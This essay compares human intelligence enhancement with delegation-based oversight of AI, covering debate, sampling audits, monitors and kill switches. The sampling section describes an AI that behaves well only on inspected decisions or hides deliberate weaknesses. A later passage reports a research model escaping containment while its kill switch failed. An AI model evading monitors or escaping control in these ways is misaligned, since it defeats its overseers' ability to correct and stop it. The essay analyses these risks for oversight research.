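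Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated a gain of about 11.5 IQ points from selecting the best of ten embryos, assuming a *v* of one half. Branwen (2017), in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, used a *v* of about one third and got an upper bound of 9 points. Benson-Tilsen cites a score that explains a little over 12 per cent of the variance, which gives between 5 and 6 points. The real gain is probably lower, because these scores partly reflect family background, which siblings share. A few points could matter to a child, but they won't give an average embryo von Neumann's intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

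Repeating the selection could achieve much more. In *iterated embryo selection*, which Shulman first described in 2009, technicians would turn stem cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, make new embryos from those, and select again. Many generations of selection would take a fraction of the time one person takes to grow up. The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells.

Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people with IQs seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. He calculates that if laboratories could raise an embryo's genetic score by ten standard deviations, its expected IQ would rise by about 50 points, or just over three standard deviations. For an embryo with an average starting point, that is less than half the gain he wants, so he would also need scores that predict IQ better, stronger selection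 or exceptional parents. The calculation also assumes that genetic effects keep adding up in combinations that no living person has. He thinks the main bottleneck is giving an altered cell the chemical markings on its DNA that a healthy embryo needs, which nobody fully knows how to do.

**Gene editing in adults** would change the same genetic variants in living brain cells. In *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), Denecke and Korpan propose using it to make alignment researchers smarter. Their evidence that editors can reach the brain comes from mice, in which researchers used a virus to make one targeted edit in about 60 per cent of neurons. Raising intelligence would take many edits, and some of the relevant genes act in childhood. Denecke and Korpan don't expect it to take people far outside the normal human range. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic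 upper limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Even half of that could make a large difference to someone who is already a leading researcher.

**Brain emulation** means copying a particular brain into a computer. As Bostrom describes it, technicians would preserve a brain, slice it thinly and photograph the slices under microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons and combine them with models of how each type of neuron works. The copy could run faster than a brain and wouldn't have to fit inside a skull. Bostrom thought this needed very advanced technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. Benson-Tilsen is less confident, because researchers know little about the processes in neurons that take longer than about five seconds, and he thinks these are essential to thought.

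Both of them worry about partial success. A crude emulation might have distorted values, and what its builders learned could be used directly to build AI. This route could increase intelligence the most, but it could also produce the AI that the enhanced people are supposed to make safe.

**Added brain tissue** would give a person more neurons. Surgeons might transplant them or connect the brain to an organoid, a small piece of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Benson-Tilsen considers transplants of more than 100 million neurons, though 100 million would add only about 0.1 per cent to the brain's roughly 86 billion. He notes some evidence that human organoids can integrate into mouse brains, but nobody knows how to grow high-quality neurons for this purpose. Another commenter on his survey, who had spent years researching enhancement, thought transplants would be harder than Benson-Tilsen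 imagined, because badly connected neurons cause more trouble than missing ones.

In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kenta Kitamura prefers organoids, which are lab-grown brain tissue, to implants for an unusual reason. He assumes that only a person's own brain can give genuine consent. The brain can't exchange information with a machine faster than the brain can process it, which limits how many decisions a person can really approve, however powerful the machine. Kitamura counts an organoid as part of the brain, so a bigger one raises that limit, but he also assumes that it increases the risk of changing who the person is. He therefore proposes combining a smaller organoid with an implant as a compromise. His argument depends on these assumptions and on another, that organoids can grow without limit, and he has no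 measurements of how much anyone would gain.

| Route | Likely gain | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting one of ten embryos | About 6 to 12 IQ points | Uses existing IVF; then a childhood and an education |
| Repeated selection | About 50 points, on Benson-Tilsen's calculation | Unsolved cell biology; then a childhood and an education |
| Gene editing in adults | At most 30 to 45 points | Probably decades of experiments |
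| Brain emulation | Possibly full superintelligence | Unknown; in one prediction market, a 48 per cent chance by 2039 |
| Added brain tissue | Unknown | Unknown |

The emulation forecast comes from a comment on Benson-Tilsen's survey. Another reader replied that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away.

### Musk's objection

In Wait But Why, Musk objects to genetics because a child takes twenty years to grow up. This is a strong objection to embryo selection, and twenty years may be too low an estimate. A commenter on *New cause area*, a 2026 forum post about human intelligence amplification, estimated that an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. A child born in December 2026 would therefore start doing research between 2046 and 2051, whereas Musk expects AI to exceed the intelligence of all humanity by about 2031.

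The objection doesn't apply directly to gene editing, emulation or added tissue, since none of them requires waiting for a child to grow up. But these routes have delays of their own. Benson-Tilsen points out in *FAQ* that geneticists can learn which variants are associated with high intelligence by studying the billions of people already alive. Nobody has comparable data on changes to adult brains. A researcher might try something on a volunteer, wait a year and have a single data point. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it would make a person better at philosophy. Adult brains have also lost much of their flexibility, and someone who did become smarter might need another ten years to master a new field.

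Work on raising adult intelligence through biology is at an early stage. *Overview of some biotech-based adult intelligence* (2025) surveys which biological changes might bring adults up to the level of existing geniuses, but says it does not research how to make those changes. Benson-Tilsen thinks adult methods would probably take decades without something on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He applies the same reasoning to implants, where each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes may take years. If he is right, Musk's objection also applies to the implants Musk proposes.

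Benson-Tilsen defends genetic enhancement by arguing that even slow help is worth speeding up. Suppose dangerous AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already. The chance of getting through 40 years without it is 0.95⁴⁰, about 13 per cent, and the chance of getting through 50 is about 8 per cent. If enhanced people could make the world safe as soon as they were ready, having them ready in year 40 instead of year 50 would reduce the risk of extinction by about 5 percentage points. If the yearly chance were 10 per cent, the reduction would be about 1 point.

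That is a reasonable argument for funding the research, given how few people do it. It is much weaker as a plan for survival, because the enhanced people still arrive too late 87 per cent of the time in the first case and more than 98 per cent in the second. Benson-Tilsen also doubts that AI will come as soon as many people expect, because he thinks today's systems get most of their abilities by copying what people have already worked out. That is harder to believe of a system that proved the Navier–Stokes result, which no person had proved.

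### Buying the time

Yudkowsky and Soares write that making people smarter than Einstein is no plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that even people enhanced that far probably couldn't align a superintelligence under the pressure of an arms race. They want to shut down frontier AI development first, and say that people who dislike enhancement can still support a shutdown.

Benson-Tilsen also wants a halt, but argues that it would only delay the danger unless people used the time to make progress on a lasting solution. If enhancement is the only such solution, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as making the halt a year longer. But pauses have so far been short. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

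Governments have mostly asked AI developers for information. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). None of these requirements limits how capable a model may be. In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

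The proposal closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares want came from Altman, who had written in 2017 that the process probably couldn't be stopped. On 30 November 2026, he and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits, revised over time, on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The suggested measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

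How long such limits would delay AI development depends on what counts as an adequate safeguard. A laboratory that accepted its own tests as proof might pass a limit within months. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody alive can tell whether an alignment method would work on a superintelligence. By their standard, the last limit before superintelligence would have to stay in place until enhanced researchers had solved the problem, which could take decades.

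## The case that people can oversee AI and take part without matching its speed

People have long directed agents who outdo them. A company's directors may meet only eight times a year, yet they oversee a chief executive who knows far more about the business than they do. A judge who has never designed a bridge can rule on whether an engineer was negligent. Clients instruct lawyers whose work they couldn't do, and voters elect legislators to pass tax laws that few voters could draft. These cases are a reason to question the view of Musk, Yudkowsky and Soares, who all doubt that people as they are now can stay in charge of AI that is much faster and cleverer than they are.

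People can oversee a faster agent by delegating to it. They set a goal, check the results and keep the power to dismiss the agent, none of which requires a fast communication channel. For example, the original US Constitution has constrained a government for more than two centuries and is about 4,500 words long, which an ordinary typist could copy out in under two hours.

Delegation also fails, but often for reasons unrelated to bandwidth. In 1999 Enron's directors waived its code of conduct so that the finance chief could run partnerships that did business with the company. Those partnerships helped hide the debts and losses that bankrupted Enron two years later. The directors had the proposal in front of them but weren't suspicious enough, and a faster link to the finance chief wouldn't have changed that.

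### Russell's machine that has a reason to ask

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted AI to have its own reason to accept being switched off, whereas a chief executive accepts dismissal because the board can enforce it legally and physically. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that the danger comes from the usual way of building AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective. A capable machine will then resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. He proposed three principles instead: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

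In Russell's example, a robot called Robbie is deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, Harriet. Robbie estimates that the booking is worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. If it books without asking, the expected value is +10. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it asks first, there is a 40 per cent chance that she stops it, for a value of 0, and a 60 per cent chance that she lets it go ahead, for an average of +30, so the expected value is 0.6 × 30 = +18. Asking is therefore worth 8 more than booking without asking, and Harriet only has to say yes or no.

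The same arithmetic gives three cases in which asking does not help. If Robbie is already sure that the booking is worth something between 0 and +20, Harriet would never refuse, so it gains nothing by asking. If she makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, asking is worth 18 − 26*e*, which drops below 10 once she errs more than about 31 per cent of the time. And if the delay reduces the value by more than 8, Robbie should book without her. Only the last case depends on speed. A brain link would let Harriet send her answer faster, but she would still have to think.

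In Russell's third principle, human behaviour includes nearly everything people have ever written, so the machine could learn from much more than their answers. Russell had little sympathy for merging with machines. He remarked that if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake somewhere. He also did not accept human-machine teams as a solution in themselves, because a team needs shared goals to begin with.

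All this depends on developers building AI his way. They mostly train language models to predict text and then reward them for good answers, which doesn't reliably give a model Robbie's uncertainty or reason to defer.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's control without alignment

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They want to limit its power, meaning its ability to change its environment, and their approach doesn't rely on the AI's motives. Even a brilliant system has little power if it can't move money or run code outside a test machine.

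Proponents of this view think speed seldom matters. AI beats people at chess because chess rewards fast sequential calculation, and a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. Proponents think few real tasks are like chess. When a task does need that speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part, and people keep control of the whole system.

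Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a person has to approve every action, either that person starts approving without checking or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer the many controls between approving everything and trusting the AI completely. Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, and a circuit breaker can halt it when it crosses a preset limit. Under the rule of "least privilege", the system gets access only to what its task requires. The owner in the earlier example, whose AI makes a thousand decisions a minute about her savings, could stay in charge without approving any of them if she capped its daily losses, barred it from paying strangers and read a monthly statement.

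They also expect that AI will have to earn its powers, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. They cite self-driving cars as evidence that careless companies lose their market, since Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. They concede that carelessness did not have this effect in social media, partly because it is so hard to trace a harm to a product. They leave military AI out of the essay, which is a large gap in a case about control.

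The critics mostly object that AI won't stay within such limits. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin recursive self-improvement, building better versions of itself, and that this will make the essay's judgements about what AI can't do "moot". Another critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls it "deeply wrong" to think that control needs no technical breakthroughs.

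Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A bank's refusal to open an account is one such limit, but it holds only as far as the bank's staff resist persuasion and its systems resist hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. They made the same prediction about forecasting world events, but recent results cast doubt on it. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). In a separate comparison, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie, according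 to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The professionals had been far ahead in 2025.

The two sides later set out what they agree on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025). They wrote that the normal-technology view will have failed if AI that matches top humans at virtually everything arrives and goes into use within a decade. They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts, that expectation proved wrong in less than a year. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that their argument is about how people deploy AI, not how capable it gets. But they have also said that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes recent evidence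 from Anthropic and OpenAI that has led many people to think such self-improvement is close.

### Checking can be cheaper than producing

Every version of the delegation argument depends on people being able to check results. Some results are far easier to check than to produce, and the clearest cases are the mathematical proofs that AI produced in the autumn of 2026. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs, was ready the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). Human referees can take months to check a long proof.

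In Lean, every step of a proof has to follow from axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. This check requires no insight into the proof and works the same way whether the author was a person or an AI a thousand times faster.

Another of these results concerns the gap between finding an answer and checking it. The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. Anyone can check a proposed choice by going down the list, but many computer scientists assumed that the time needed to find one grows exponentially with the number of values. OpenAI's AI refuted that assumption with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Finding an answer is therefore easier than many experts had supposed, but whether it is always about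 as easy as checking one, which is roughly the P versus NP problem, remains open.

Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written. People still have to judge whether that statement is the one they meant, which is easy to get wrong. For natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0, and so does any number divided by zero. Someone who forgets these conventions can write a statement that is true in Lean but doesn't mean what they intended. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them. A careful reader also checks for axioms the AI added.

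Still, the statement is usually a tiny fraction of the length of the proof. In November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) reports that the exponent is formalised in Lean. To understand the theorem, a reader needs to know only the definition of the exponent and the number 9/4, and can leave checking the proof to Lean's kernel.

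The same method works for software if someone has written down precisely what the software should do. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that writing this specification is a surprisingly large part of the effort of outsourcing software, and they expect it to become a larger part of human work. Nobody can write such a specification for a merger or a school curriculum, and it may take years to find out whether the AI's advice was good.

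### Checking a sample

An inspector who can't check everything can check some decisions at random. Suppose a share *p* of an AI's decisions are faulty. One random decision is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So the chance of catching at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of decisions are faulty, checking 300 randomly chosen ones has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fault. The total number of decisions barely affects that chance, so 300 checks work as well for a billion decisions as for a hundred thousand. At two minutes each, the 300 checks take ten hours. If the inspector overlooks half of the faults she reads, the chance falls to about 78 per cent, and she needs 600 checks to bring it back to 95 per cent.

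Checking a small sample of decisions is unlikely to catch a rare disaster. If one decision in a million is catastrophic, 300 checks have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding one. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about three million checks, or some fifty years of full-time work for one person. An AI that makes a thousand decisions a minute would make its first catastrophic decision after about 17 hours, on average.

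Sampling also finds an AI's errors only after it has made them, and by then there may be many. An O'Reilly article on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay criticizes them for only touching on this risk. In the past, a person had to make each decision to turn away a qualified woman or minority applicant, but a biased AI can make millions of these decisions before anyone looks at a sample.

The formula also assumes that the decisions an inspector reads are like the ones she doesn't. If an AI could tell which 300 she would read, it could behave perfectly on those and misbehave on the rest. She can guard against this by drawing the sample after the work is finished, but that doesn't help with a fault that looks fine when she reads it, such as a deliberate weakness disguised as ordinary code. If each check has almost no chance of exposing the fault, adding more checks helps little. Even Narayanan and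 Kapoor agreed with their critics, in the Asterisk statement, that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current path, often in ways that evaluations don't detect.

### Debate before a human judge

Another AI could point out faults that a person wouldn't spot alone. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to do this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements for their own side and against the other. A human judge picks the winner. Since training rewards only the winner, each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. The researchers hope that defending a lie is harder than refuting it.

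Suppose two systems, Alice and Bob, disagree about the total of a million invoices. Alice has to state a subtotal for each half of the list, and a judge checks that the two add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong, and Bob picks that half. She splits it again and he picks again. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single invoice, so the judge checks 20 small additions and one invoice instead of adding up a million numbers. If Alice was right from the start, the invoice matches her figure and Bob loses.

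Irving, Christiano and Amodei used complexity theory to work out which questions a judge could answer with help from AI. They modelled the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Without help, such a judge can answer questions in the class P. If one AI supplies an answer along with evidence the judge can check, the judge can handle the class NP. With a debate of polynomially many turns, the judge can handle PSPACE, which covers every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the primes among the first 2ⁿ numbers, where the judge could test any single number but, for large *n*, could never test them all.

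The theorem makes the strong assumption that both sides play optimally. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explained that the honest side might have to simulate exponentially many steps of a computation to do so. They designed protocols in which it needs to simulate only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

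In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a judge would have to read in a debate where one side writes down every step of a computation and the other points to a step it disputes. If the computation consists of *s* elementary logic operations, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For a trillion operations, that is about 43 bits, or about four seconds at the 10 bits per second that Musk gave for typing on a phone. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper lists as an open problem whether debates between real language models would need so little reading.

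A dishonest debater can win with an argument so long and tangled that the honest debater, even knowing the conclusion is false, may not be able to find the step that fails. Barnes and Christiano ran into such "obfuscated arguments" in 2020, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Bob avoids this problem in the invoice example because he always knows which subtotal is wrong. The theory also assumes that the judge's final question is small enough to answer correctly. Many questions people care about don't break down that far, and on those a judge may prefer the more fluent speaker.

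### How much a halt is worth

A person who can't follow the work can still stop it. A choice between "stop" and "continue" conveys at most one bit on average, and only about 0.011 bits if the overseer stops the system at one check in a thousand. Picking out one of a million running jobs takes 20 bits, or two seconds of typing at Musk's rate. No implant could improve much on that, so the value of a halt depends on whether it comes in time, whether the person knows enough to order it, and whether anybody has to obey.

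On 18 November 2026 OpenAI described its controls for models still in development. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In 35 seconds the AI that manages the savings would make about 580 more decisions, which is acceptable to the owner if she can reverse them. But if sending out a single file does the harm, 35 seconds is far too long, and a person couldn't have given the order soon enough anyway. OpenAI therefore leaves the quickest decision to a machine, which stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

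Another of OpenAI's rules probably does more to make up for human slowness. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, the flagged process halts. Because the default is to stop, the company loses computing time when people are slow, rather than control of the model. But the model may still have half an hour to act, and the safeguards have to work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that in the September incident that led to the pause, the research model had escaped through a gap in the network filtering and the kill switch failed.

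Knowing when to stop an AI system is harder than stopping it. OpenAI uses automated systems to check its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, and puts the computing overhead at 20 per cent. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

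The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly and remember that people tend to rely on machines too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

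The article's reference to a safe state matters because stopping a system isn't always safe. A system that balances a power grid can do more damage by stopping than by continuing to work badly. The article doesn't set a time limit in seconds, and it qualifies the overseers' abilities with the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". It also can't make a system understandable if nobody knows how to do that.

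Human authority over AI depends partly on who has the power to stop it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. If the developer also assesses that documentation, nobody outside the company can block the run. Hashim and colleagues report that California's proposals of November 2026 include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for laboratories.

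### A share and a say

Even if people can control AI, they may wonder what they would live on. People can own property and vote, so they can have a share of what AI produces and a say in how it is used, even if they contribute nothing to its work. This makes them different from house cats, to which Musk compared people who didn't merge with AI.

Ownership is the simplest way for people to share in AI's profits, because dividends don't depend on how fast a shareholder works. Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents, including infants, a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Something similar could be done with AI companies, although the sums would have to grow. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues. A tenth of that, divided equally among the roughly 340 million people in the United States, would be a one-time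 payment of about $380 each.

Votes and legal rights don't depend on productivity either. A retired person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. Courts protect a child's inheritance, and a patient in a coma keeps the right not to be killed. People who can do nothing for the economy already have these rights, even against people who are much cleverer and quicker.

These rights are only as strong as the institutions behind them. Most people own few shares or none, and a vote on AI policy has little effect if the government can't make a laboratory stop. States may also have granted such rights partly because they needed people's labour and taxes, a need that stronger AI could remove. Gabriel Unger and Narayanan would rather preserve that need, and *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) calls for more research into AI that makes teams of people more capable and less into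 AI that replaces them.

### What advocates of merging can reply

The best reply is that delegation has worked among agents of similar ability and speed. A chief executive knows more than the directors, but he is one person who needs sleep and can go to prison, and equally able people can audit and replace him. Clients catch bad lawyers with help from good lawyers. Formal authority counts for less when the gap is wider. For example, a regent rules in practice even though the child king has full legal power over him.

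Speed further weakens the comparison. If an AI worked a thousand times faster than its directors, then between quarterly meetings it would do work that would take them about 250 years. They could read a summary, but they would be relying on the AI's own account of its work.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose that simpler, more reliable AI systems monitor more capable but less trustworthy ones. These monitors could match the speed of the systems they oversee, but it is less clear whether they could match their ability. In the Asterisk statement, the critics accept that controls of this kind can work on weaker AI but expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. People would also have to decide which monitors to believe, and if two monitors disagreed about something no human understood, the people in charge would again face a question they couldn't judge. Someone persuaded by these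 objections will want the person in charge to be as fast and capable as the AI.

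## Is the speed of human communication the limit?

A faster link to a computer would help people keep up with AI only if they could think much faster than they can speak or type. Musk assumes they can, but the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements from most of the past century and estimated that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. By that estimate, people can already speak and type roughly as fast as they think.

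### Ten bits per second

Their simplest example is a typist copying a handwritten manuscript. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, and an English word has about five characters. Each character conveys only about one bit, because English is so predictable. That gives

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Most people type more slowly. Zimmer (2024) reported in The New York Times that researchers in Finland analysed 136 million keystrokes and found an average typing speed of 51 words a minute. That works out at about 4 bits per second. A lecturer speaking at a pace an audience can follow comfortably says about 160 words a minute, or 13 bits per second. So Musk is right that thumbs and keyboards slow people down, but an ordinary typist could triple their output by dictating.

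Speech needs muscles too, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. In 2023 a teenager, Tommy Cherry, studied a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it in a little over 7. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 11.8 bits per second. If his hands had been the bottleneck, he should have needed far less time to look at the cube than to turn it.

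Cherry also had to memorise the arrangement, which may have slowed him down. Memory contests can't rule this out, but they suggest that it makes little difference how long people have to remember. One champion looked through a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds and recalled the order after a five-minute wait. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the champion took in 17.7 bits per second, faster than Cherry, who had a much shorter wait.

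Zheng and Meister's other figures range from about 5 to 50 bits per second:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the right key when one of several lamps lights up | About 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest rank | About 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
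| Listening to English | About 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects flashed on a screen | 30–50 |

The Tetris figure seems to be an arithmetic error. Zheng and Meister count 36 possible placements for the T-shaped piece, which is 5.2 bits, and the best players place three or four pieces a second, which gives 16 to 21 bits per second. The figure for speech is probably too high, because it counts the sounds and ignores much of the redundancy in language. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites an estimate of about 13 bits per second for the words.

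The top figure comes from an experiment in which people saw 16 line drawings for half a second and most could name two. If each name is a choice from about a thousand common nouns, that is 20 bits, or 40 bits per second. But this is the rate for a short burst, because saying the two names takes longer than half a second and nobody kept up that pace for a minute.

None of these corrections changes the order of magnitude. A rate of 50 bits per second instead of 10 would still leave unexplained why people take in so much information and do so little with it. A single cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye has some 6 million cones, so it can gather about 1.6 billion bits per second, of which the typist uses 10.

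Zheng and Meister describe this as a difference between an "outer brain" and an "inner brain". The outer brain handles a huge number of sights, sounds and muscle commands in parallel. The inner brain combines the few bits that matter at the moment with memories and goals, and chooses what to do. It seems to work on one thing at a time. At a party, the ears pick up every conversation nearby, but the listener follows only one. Even a chess grandmaster considers possible moves one at a time.

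The limit is a pattern found in measurements, and nobody knows what causes it. A single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the entire person. The prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in decisions, has about a billion neurons, and in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister said there was no useful theory of why it needs so many. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. He may be right, but it is hard to be sure while the cause is unknown.

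### What Musk's implant would carry

In a section of their paper titled "The Musk illusion", Zheng and Meister discuss why many people feel that their inner life is far richer than anything they can express as it happens. They compare this to the feeling that a whole scene is sharp and colourful, although people see detail only near the centre of their gaze. The scene seems sharp everywhere because they find detail wherever they look. Similarly, a person could do or think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, and so has the impression of being able to do them all at once, but in practice does only one.

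They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, however many electrodes he had, and that he could use a telephone instead. *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported*, in The Intrinsic Perspective, likewise concludes that people are "innately bottlenecked by biology" and would gain little from telepathy with a machine.

The prediction goes somewhat beyond the evidence. All the measurements come from people using their own eyes, hands and voices, and Jiang points out that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist unmeasured. He doubts that it could be faster by orders of magnitude. Mammal brains differ several thousandfold in volume, yet their electrical rhythms have much the same timing. He cites a suggestion that muscles set the pace, since muscle proteins differ little between mammals. A brain that evolved to move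 a body would have gained nothing from forming intentions a thousand times faster than the body could act. This evolutionary argument makes a very fast inner stream less likely, but it isn't a measurement of thought.

At 120 words a minute, someone could type an 80,000-word book in about 11 hours. Authors take months or years because they have to decide what to write. If people had a backlog of finished thoughts that they couldn't get out quickly enough, they would presumably type or talk whenever they could, but Musk's own estimate of their average output over a day implies that they spend most of their time doing neither.

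Jiang also notes that a few words can call up a great deal of knowledge if speaker and listener already share it. For example, an assistant who organised last year's conference could plan the next one from the instruction "The same as last year, but in Lisbon", while a stranger would need pages of instructions. As AI systems learn more about their users, people can get more done with the same 10 bits per second. This is a further reason to doubt premise 3, that slow communication keeps people from sharing in AI's abilities.

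For people who can't speak or move, though, the channel is the bottleneck, because they may have formed a sentence and have no way to express it. An implant that gave them the speed of ordinary speech would change their lives, but it would bring them level with other people, not with AI.

### Why read so much of the brain?

Matt Angle runs Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, so he has a commercial interest in fast ones. His main technical point in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* is that an implant has to collect much more data than the decision it is trying to detect contains, because the neural activity that reveals the decision is noisy and spread over many cells. A decision may amount to 10 bits, but an implant needs to record far more than 10 bits per second to find it. Similarly, a police camera needs a high-resolution image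 to read a number plate with only a few characters.

Extra electrodes can still be useful given Zheng and Meister's findings, because they can make an implant faster and more accurate until it conveys what its user has decided. After that, extra data can't produce decisions the user hasn't made. Angle agrees, writing that a device with complete access to someone's thoughts could transmit everything they wanted to do over a 100-bit-per-second telephone modem from 1959.

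Angle disagrees more strongly about what implants are for. Zheng and Meister suggest that most paralysed people, who can still hear and speak, could direct a robotic exoskeleton by voice. The robot would predict what they wanted, and a command like "Siri: sip beer" would be enough. Angle replies that not everyone wants a beer poured into their mouth. He says people want to feel that they are moving their own limbs, and those who have lost their sight want to see their children's faces, which a spoken description can't replace.

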